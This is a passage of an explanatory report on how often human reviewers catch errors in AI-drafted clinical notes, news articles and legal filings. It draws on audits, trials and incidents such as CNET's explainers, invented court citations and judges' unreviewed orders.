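AI scribes raise the same question on a larger scale, because a clinician may sign a note after every visit and other clinicians will rely on it for years. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that the safety of these notes depends on whether the reviewer is competent at reviewing and whether the review happens. It concludes that the published evidence addresses neither. Much of the research measures time saved or counts errors in the drafts.

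In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe. They assessed 356 of their own drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen of the drafts, or 5.3 percent, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In one, the scribe had added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. The count includes only errors the physicians noticed, so the true number may be higher.

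Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9 percent of them unedited. If serious errors were as common in those unedited notes as in the ones the physicians assessed, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The real figure could be lower, because doctors presumably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones. The estimate also excludes edited notes that still contained a serious error.

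A larger audit shows how much such counts depend on how strictly reviewers judge errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two of the scribes had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. But when the researchers replaced the AI reviewers' strict instructions with lenient ones, the reviewers confirmed 79 percent of a sample of suspected errors, up from 9.3 percent. A hospital or vendor that quotes an error rate therefore has to explain what it counted as an error. No clinician had edited these notes, so the audit can't show what a clinician's sign-off adds.

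To measure what clinicians catch, researchers have to compare the AI draft with the version the clinician approved. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that did this at a children's emergency department. The researchers analysed 58 discharge documents drafted by an AI model and 59 that staff had put together from standard templates. In the AI drafts, the model had made 22 additions that nothing in the patient's record supported, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82 percent). The model had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six (27 percent), which left 20 errors of these two kinds in the approved documents.

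The clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, or 83 percent. That happens to be close to their catch rate for unsupported additions, but it is three times their catch rate for abbreviations. Abbreviations can matter because "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. In this trial, though, the assessors found no discrepancy with serious consequences in the final records that doctors would use. This is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5 percent.

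Review also worked fairly well at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for the same 50 past cases. An audit of the drafts found one piece of invented content, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know how each note had been produced, rated the edited notes as more complete and more correct than notes the six had written without AI.

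The same raters scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness, at 4.45 out of 5 compared with 4.38 for the edited versions. The physicians' edits made the notes more concise but may have made them slightly less accurate. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each draft.

Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes are often substantive. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* compared drafts and final notes from 200 visits. The most common changes concerned clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40 percent), symptoms (30.3 percent) and prescriptions (27.3 percent), while only 7.2 percent concerned style. Because the study looked only at edits, it doesn't show which problems clinicians missed.

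Some of the errors that clinicians miss come to light later. In August 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, had found such errors in the public health service's records. The same month, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) described a woman who had agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. Patients can find mistakes like these because they know their own history, but they are less likely to recognise a wrong dose.

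### What the draft leaves out

The mushrooms and the unapplied splint are invented content, which researchers call hallucination. An omission is something that came up during the visit and belongs in the note but is missing from the draft. At Davis, the physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent.

Other studies also find more omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, medical residents read scripts of 11 real visits aloud to two commercial AI scribes, then checked the 44 resulting drafts. Biro and Ratwani, who describe the same test, report 127 errors, most often omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a study of nearly 13,000 sentences with an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable because,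 as Fox and colleagues explain, the first is a share of the sentences in the transcript and the second a share of the sentences in the note.

The size of the gap depends on the auditor, because a good note leaves out most of a conversation and each auditor has to decide which missing details matter. Omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23.1 percent in their own. The Seoul audit found six omissions in the AI drafts, but when the physicians wrote their own notes on those cases, they left out the same detail 58 percent of the time, so the detail was probably not very important.

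Some omissions are dangerous, though, and there is good reason to expect reviewers to miss them. One draft at Davis left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, an omission the physician rated 4 out of 5 for severity. A doctor reading the draft with the false instruction to take aspirin can see the word "aspirin" and ask whether that was the plan. But the draft with the omission reads perfectly well, so to notice the gap, the doctor has to remember the conversation and compare it with the note, which is part of the work the scribe was meant to save.

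Physicians' memory of a visit also fades with time. The Davis physicians typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, but they made a quarter of their assessments more than 21 hours after it. A colleague who reads the signed note a year later has no memory of the visit and will probably assume that the patient never mentioned losing weight.

Direct evidence that human reviewers miss more omissions than false statements is more limited than this reasoning suggests. The clearest measurements are of AI reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The models scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent.

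Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in Biro's experiment caught harmful omissions about as often as factual mistakes, so this weakness may be peculiar to machines. But a physician answering a portal message has the patient's own words on the screen, and the child's symptoms were there to read beside the draft that ignored them, whereas a physician checking a visit note usually has only the note and a memory of the visit. The Seoul study doesn't show whether physicians catch omissions either, because Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians had deleted the invented splint but not whether they had restored the six missing details.

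Clinicians also catch some kinds of false statement more often than others. In the children's emergency department, they removed most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, although both were visible in the text. Like an omission, a wrong expansion that fits the context gives a reader no reason to stop, whereas an unexpected claim such as an invented splint does.

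Fox and colleagues found that their AI reviewers detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This gave them specific facts to check instead of a vague question about whether anything was missing. A clinician could work through such a list too, provided the clinic keeps a recording or transcript. The method is still weak as an automatic safeguard. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had one and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes.

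## What editors catch in AI-written journalism

Medical researchers have compared AI drafts with the versions that clinicians approved, but newsrooms have published almost no similar studies. The evidence on editors is mostly mistakes that reached readers, plus a few audits and internal tests.

### CNET's promise and its audit

In November 2022 CNET began using its AI tool to draft short explainers on personal finance, publishing up to 12 a day. Readers had to hover over the byline, "CNET Money Staff", to learn that a machine had drafted them. According to Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles*, CNET claimed that human staff had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" every article. This claim went further than Gannett's later note, which mentions review but not fact-checking.

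In January 2023 Futurism, a rival site, revealed that CNET was publishing AI-written articles, and then found errors in one explaining compound interest. The article implied that $10,000 saved at 3 percent would earn $10,300 in interest after a year; the correct figure is $300. CNET corrected this and four other mistakes in the article, including one about the cost of a car loan, but only after Futurism had pointed some of them out. Vice reported that the correction appeared less than an hour after the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, published a post saying that a human editor had reviewed each article.

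The interest error is easy to miss when reading only for sense, because $10,300 is the correct balance at the end of the year. An editor who subtracts the starting balance will catch it immediately.

The CNET Money team then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41. Guglielmo described a "small number" of the corrections as substantial. These matter most to readers, and five would mean a serious error in 6.5 percent of the articles, while ten would mean 13 percent. The faults CNET called minor included transposed numbers, which can be serious in financial advice. Engadget reported that CNET also replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", and that CNET said either the editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed them.

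The catch rate can't be calculated from the audit without the original drafts, but CNET's staff did find dozens of faults that remained after the first review. This suggests that the first reviewers lacked time or attention more than knowledge, although CNET didn't tell Gizmodo whether the same editors did both reviews.

CNET paused the tool and made its claim of review more prominent. It gave the editor of each AI-drafted article a shared byline because, as Guglielmo put it in MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*, every article is "reviewed and modified by a human editor". The byline identified the responsible editor but gave readers no more evidence that the editor would catch mistakes.

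### Errors in text that editors knew came from AI

CNET's case is close to a direct test of the label because the editors knew that AI had drafted the text, were supposed to check it, and approved it with errors. Few later incidents meet all three conditions, but an experiment at the Daily Beast, an American political news site, may. The site used AI to write 150-word news summaries. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the site's guardrails.

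McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee in California and has about 30 newspapers in total, uses a "content scaling agent" built on the AI model Claude to rewrite published stories for new audiences. Its instructions require humans to review the output before publication, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. In April 2026 the Bee used the tool to produce an article on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) found that the reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the AI version and missed the mistake.

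Few reviewers would be better qualified than these reporters, who knew the subject and could check the text against their own reporting. Their familiarity may even have made errors harder to spot, because a sentence that merges two women's accounts can consist entirely of details the reporters recognise as true. Clinicians had similar trouble spotting wrongly expanded abbreviations that fitted the context.

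The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, told CJR that journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and that an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Farmer was responding to a question about an error the review had missed, yet he cited the review as evidence of accuracy.

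The Bee's AI rewrites name a top editor under "edited by" and carry a note about the AI tool. They don't name the reporters, whose union has withheld their names in protest. More than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists have taken a position on its use of AI, according to CapRadio (2026). In April 2026, McClatchy's tool stopped automatically adding an AI notice to one type of article, and an executive told staff that stories reporters "substantially" rework may not need one. Like the EU's exemption, this approach lets publishers leave out the disclosure if people have worked on the AI draft.

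McClatchy papers also publish AI-compiled lists that summarise several of their own articles. In one, the Idaho Statesman reported that a Boise brewery was closing, four months after the brewery had announced it would stay open. The Statesman had accurately reported both the plan to close and its reversal. The list's summary matched the first report, so an editor would have had to look for later news to catch the error. The co-owner told The Stranger that sales had fallen by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month.

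Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters whose work goes into them don't normally see them before publication. Union members checked dozens of published lists and found errors in many. Those errors are a reason to do a proper audit, but the union's check shouldn't be treated as one, because The Stranger gives no exact count and the union was bargaining for limits on AI.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

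Other incidents began with a reporter using AI for research. In April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". The quotation was actually an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as his words. Tobitt records that the paper corrected it more than two weeks later, with an editors' note saying that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned". Unless the reporter, who was the paper's Canada bureau chief, mentioned the tool, an editor would have seen an ordinary quotation attributed to a named speech.

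The technology site Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter in March 2026 over a similar mistake. The reporter had pasted a source's blog post into ChatGPT and ended up with a paraphrase in quotation marks. The same month, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 newsletter posts (28 percent) by Peter Vandermeersch, the paper's former editor-in-chief. That figure describes one writer's habits, so it doesn't measure how well an editor's review works.

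An editor can catch an invented quotation only by checking it against the speech or interview, and editors don't do that for every quotation from a trusted colleague. Ars Technica has banned reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source. If reporters follow that rule, editors have fewer invented quotations to catch.

Sometimes editors don't know that AI was involved. In 2025, Wired and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist. Wired concluded that its story was an AI fabrication after an unusual payment request raised suspicion. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by a fake author in April 2026, and its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. Edwards said the column itself had not seemed unusual.

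Editors read these articles as human work, so the incidents mainly test whether they can recognise AI text and fake identities, and provide less evidence about fact-checking. Wired admitted that the Blanchard story did not get a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor. Press Gazette later could not verify the people named in Blanchard's articles, which suggests that a routine check of sources would have exposed the problem.

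### Reviews that did not happen

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, according to PEN America, a writers' organisation. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The Sun-Times said that the list went into the paper "without review from our editorial team". Looking up the titles would have exposed the problem within minutes. The incident shows that a newspaper's name on a page doesn't guarantee that its editors have read it, but it doesn't show how well editors review.

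Procedures at the Danish newspaper Politiken "always require human control and approval" of AI-generated fact boxes, but in May 2025 the newspaper published one with false claims about an author's books and prizes. The editor-in-chief said nobody had fact-checked it. Readers who knew about the requirement would have trusted the fact box more than it deserved.

Stray chatbot messages are another sign of missing review. In May 2026 an article in The Telegraph about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping included a paragraph offering "two additional subheads" to maintain a "broadsheet pace". Such messages are an unintended test of review, similar to errors seeded on purpose. Nearly anyone who read the paragraph would notice the message, so either nobody read the final text closely or somebody pasted the message in after the last check.

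In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT found that many articles on the Belgian websites of Elle and Marie Claire carried the names and AI-generated portraits of journalists who didn't exist. An executive at the magazines' publisher said the company was testing entirely AI-created articles that "have not been editorially reviewed". The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team "subsequently reviewed and edited" them. The staff may have done so, but readers can't tell from the notice alone.

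Politico's journalists had a stronger safeguard, a union contract that required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. During the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico published live AI summaries on its homepage without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that generated 500-word policy reports with no editorial review. The union took the company to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports.

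Those details come from the winning side, but Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision. The company later agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

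The Politico case shows that people can enforce a promise of review if they can see whether the review takes place and have a contract to rely on. Politico's journalists had both advantages, which readers usually lack, and it still took them 15 months to get a ruling. Since no editor checked the AI-generated text, the case can't show how many errors an editor would have caught.

### Errors stopped before publication

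Lists of published mistakes leave out every error that an editor caught before publication. A fair assessment should include those errors too, but newsrooms seldom count them.

The Washington Post tested an AI tool that turns its journalism into personalised podcasts. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts failed to meet the Post's standards in three rounds of tests. The true share of bad scripts was probably lower, because the Post had told testers to fail any script they were unsure about. The tests measured the quality of the drafts, not how many errors editors catch. The Post released the tool anyway in December 2025, labelled as a work in progress, and staff soon reported misattributed and invented quotations. As with a chatbot's answers, editors can't check every personalised script in advance.

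Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025 and said that 99 percent of them met its standards, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) reported that it had corrected at least three dozen by late March. Both figures could be right, since a 1 percent failure rate would produce 36 bad summaries out of 3,600. But Bloomberg's journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, and the 99 percent figure doesn't show how many bad summaries they removed before readers saw them.

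*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports a small experiment in which professional journalists edited AI scripts for short news videos. An editor found six major errors and eight minor ones in the journalists' work. AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, which the journalists had not caught before filming. Many were faults of style, such as empty dialogue. One script had a character talk about "training my own railings". When asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The count excludes any errors the journalists fixed.

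Editors have had some success asking writers about their sources, which can expose problems that aren't visible in a polished text. In June 2025 The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue because its editors suspected that AI had written seven of the articles they had commissioned. When they asked the writers about their sources, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for people they had supposedly interviewed.

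Larger newsrooms could routinely count the errors their editors catch. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI plays a part in more than 200 stories a day and a human checks every one. Logging the serious errors these reviewers correct, and auditing the published stories for those they miss, would give a catch rate within weeks.

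### Undisclosed AI and the human baseline

CNET defended its tool partly by pointing out, fairly, that humans make mistakes too. The AI explainers made up about 1 percent of what CNET published at the time, and without a similar audit of the other 99 percent, nobody can say whether 41 corrections in 77 articles was unusual for the site. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses published corrections to sort human errors into types, but those corrections can't show how often humans err because they cover only mistakes that somebody noticed.

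*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) surveys 186,000 articles, using the AI detector Pangram to estimate how many involved AI. Pangram's developers co-wrote the study. The researchers then checked 200 articles by hand for false claims. They found at least one in 41 of the 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, and in five of the 100 it had classed as human-written.

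Given the sample sizes, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 51 percent for the AI articles and from 2 to 11 percent for the human ones. Even at the closest ends of those ranges, the AI articles would be wrong almost three times as often. Misclassification is unlikely to explain the difference, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT was widely available.

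The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers counted any false claim, so the 41 percent isn't a rate of serious errors. AI use was also more common at newspapers with smaller circulations, which probably have fewer editors, so some of the gap may reflect the newspapers instead of the AI. One AI-flagged article about its own newspaper's history gave the print schedule as five days a week instead of two. Almost anyone who worked there could have corrected that, so it is hard to believe that a colleague checked the article carefully.

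The study also doesn't show how many of the AI articles an editor had reviewed, so careful review might work well but be rare. If editors had properly checked half of the 100 AI articles and brought them down to the human rate of 5 percent, about 77 percent of the other half would need to contain a false claim to produce a total of 41. That rate is high, but not impossible for unchecked AI text. The published comparison with human-written articles is therefore a strong argument against trusting AI-written news in general, but a weaker one against trusting such news when a competent editor has checked it.

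Newspapers rarely tell readers when an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues looked for disclosures in 200 AI-flagged articles from different newspapers and found them in seven, or 3.5 percent. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Nondisclosure can also weaken the review, because an editor who doesn't know a contributor used AI has less reason to check for invented quotations.

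Opinion pages are especially exposed to this problem because much of the writing comes from outside the newsroom. In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7 percent of their other articles. Editors disagree about what to do. The Journal lets opinion authors use AI without disclosing it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*). When the journalism publication Nieman Lab asked 24 American newspapers, none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written opinion piece (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

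Researchers could find out whether review accounts for some of the difference in error rates only if newspapers and reporters told them which AI-drafted articles someone had checked. Russell and colleagues followed ten reporters who had published several AI-flagged articles. None disclosed AI use to readers, and none of those the researchers emailed replied.

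## What lawyers and judges catch in AI-drafted legal text

A lawyer who signs a false court filing may have to pay a fine or answer to a disciplinary body, while an editor who approves a false AI-written article may have to publish a correction. American lawyers sign every brief they file. In federal trial courts, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes, based on it, that the factual claims have evidence behind them and the legal arguments have a basis in law.

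The signature therefore works as a human-reviewed label backed by a penalty. It covers the whole document, whether the lawyer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote it, and identifies the person responsible for it. Like the EU's definition of human review, Rule 11 doesn't guarantee a result, so a lawyer who inquired properly and still missed an error hasn't necessarily broken the rule. But when a filing cites an invented court case, a judge can usually infer from the citation alone that nobody checked it, because anyone who looked up the case would have failed to find it.

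### Certificates for AI-drafted filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, penalised two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some judges then began requiring filers to certify that a person had checked any AI output. At least 14 federal trial courts had addressed the issue by December 2023 (eDiscovery Today, 2023). A lawyer interviewed by TechNewsWorld said more than 300 federal judges had orders or local rules on AI. That count includes judges who don't require certification.

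In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate for court filings. Filers would have declared either that they had not used generative AI or that all the generated text, including the legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (quoted in King & Spalding, 2024). This required more than checking that the cited cases exist, but "a human" need not be a lawyer, so a paralegal's approval might have been enough.

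The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI rule in June 2024. Many lawyers had objected that existing rules already guard against false information, Bloomberg Law reported. In *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse a violation. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision to drop the rule a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

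A Nebraska case supports the court's decision. On 4 December 2026 the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted checking too little but denied that generative AI had written the section, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Without establishing where the citations came from, the judges struck them and the arguments built on them, and referred the lawyer to the court's disciplinary counsel. Under a rule that applied only to AI text, they would first have had to decide whether AI wrote the section.

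Lawyers may also use AI without thinking of it as drafting. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

More recent proposals spell out what a lawyer has to check, while "reasonable inquiry" leaves the method to the lawyer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes two of them. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that signing a filing should count as a statement that its citations, quotations and holdings (the legal conclusions of past cases) are not fabricated.

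### An order that nobody checked

Judges sign documents too. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry T. Wingate's court in Mississippi issued an emergency order in a lawsuit by a teachers' union and others against state officials. Three days later, the court replaced the order because of factual errors. Wingate (2025) explained what happened in a letter prompted by a Senate inquiry.

A law clerk, a junior lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, used the AI search tool Perplexity to synthesise public information from the case file. The clerk could have checked the result against the file. Drafts in Judge Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify, but this draft went through none of them. Wingate could have stopped it, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that he signed the ruling. The court then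 published it.

The defendants' lawyers found the errors and asked for a correction. The lawyers on the union's side could have found them too, but they had won the order and had less reason to look. Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter, he blamed "a lapse in human oversight" but did not explain how his signature ended up on an unreviewed draft.

A similar failure occurred in New Jersey, where Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which broke a policy the judge had communicated only verbally. According to Neals (2025), the early draft went onto the public record on 30 June 2025 without the usual review, and defence lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. Until then, anyone could have cited the draft as a federal court's opinion.

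Between them, the two rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case, and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals has put the AI ban in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft independently before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case or quotation, but a clerk would have to check the case file to learn that a person named in the order has nothing to do with the lawsuit.

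Like the Sun-Times reading list, these rulings can't show how well proper review works, because neither received it. They do show the value of an opponent paid to find mistakes, which newspapers and hospitals don't have. That safeguard can also fail. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted bogus citations from an order that one side's lawyer had drafted for it, according to Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*.

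### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 1,390 of those 2,334 cases date from 2026, and about 940 from earlier years.

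The numbers have fallen during 2026, though, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 with more than a month to go. The recent figures may rise, since Charlotin relies partly on referrals and searches that can find a decision long after a court issues it.

Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800, roughly a third, involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Only the lawyers' cases are evidence about review by a qualified professional. Some of the overall growth in cases may also come from more people going to court without a lawyer. The Decoder reports that the self-represented share of federal civil lawsuits stayed at about 11 percent for two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

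Penalties range from a warning to paying fees, being reported to the bar or having the case dismissed. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers caught with invented citations still win because they were right on the merits.

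The database can't provide an error rate because, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented incidents among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. The incident count is already out of date, since Vaquill (2026) found 1,492 American cases in the database in October. The 40 million figure is also too broad, because it includes cases in which nobody used AI or cited any earlier decision.

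A better denominator would be the number of AI-drafted filings, which is hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one AI detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Suppose that lawyers reviewed and filed 50,000 AI-assisted documents whose drafts each contained an invented case. If courts later found invented cases in 1,000 of the filings and there were no others, the lawyers caught 98 percent. If another nine went unnoticed for each one the courts found, 10,000 got through and the lawyers caught 80 percent. The database would list the same 1,000 filings in both scenarios.

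### Finding a case and reading it

Checking that a case exists usually takes minutes. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that takes a citation and opens the matching case. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented, because free databases are incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports 132 genuine citations that returned nothing in Free Law Project's database. A careful lawyer would have to look for such cases elsewhere, perhaps in a paid service.

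Even this simple check can fail if a lawyer thinks software has already done it. A law firm representing the insurer State Farm submitted eight filings that contained invented authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked citations itself, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*.

Checking that a case supports the argument takes legal skill. The lawyer has to read the decision, separate what the court ruled from what it merely mentioned, and compare the ruling with the sentence in the brief. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point passes a database search and may survive a skim, because it often concerns a related area of law. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described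 asking legal research tools about the insanity defence in Missouri and getting a plausible answer that misstated the case it cited.

By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 known incidents then in Charlotin's database (42 percent) involved someone citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how a lawyer can remove fake quotations from a brief and still misstate the law. In January 2026 the defendants complained to the court that the opposing brief used made-up quotations and misstated the law. A day later the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising it with AI without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the new version dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, so the defendants had to complain again.

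No published experiment seems to have measured how often practising lawyers notice unsupported citations. A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, described by Midwest Frontier AI, didn't measure this either; it compared about 100 law students who used AI either from the start or only as a final editor. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Experience may have made the first group more careful, but students who check more will also find more fakes.

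To test AI checkers, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added AI-written case summaries, most of which were wrong. A checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4 percent. It found 83.2 percent of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references. About three in five of its warnings were false alarms, which a lawyer would have to investigate. A checker using Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but found only 62.8 percent of the errors.

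AI checkers do better when they already have the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), the best models judged up to 97 percent of claims correctly when given the full court opinion. They were worse at recognizing when an opinion didn't address a claim than when it contradicted one. The AI reviewers of medical notes had the same trouble with omissions.

How many errors a lawyer has to catch depends on the drafting tool. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and looked up the citations. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 74 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation.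 Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure. The models tested were the defaults for free users, and newer ones may do better.

Figures for specialised research tools are older. Stanford HAI reports that in a Stanford test, two tools gave incorrect information more than 17 percent of the time, and Westlaw's tool did so more than 34 percent of the time. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the test appears to cover older versions of the tools, so its results can't be used as current error rates.

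Demir's experiment helps explain why AI cites real cases for points they don't support. Models had to choose which holding a court had cited. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case, leaving "none of these" as the correct choice. The six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most were small, cheap models, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger systems may make this mistake less often.

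### Do penalties make review reliable?

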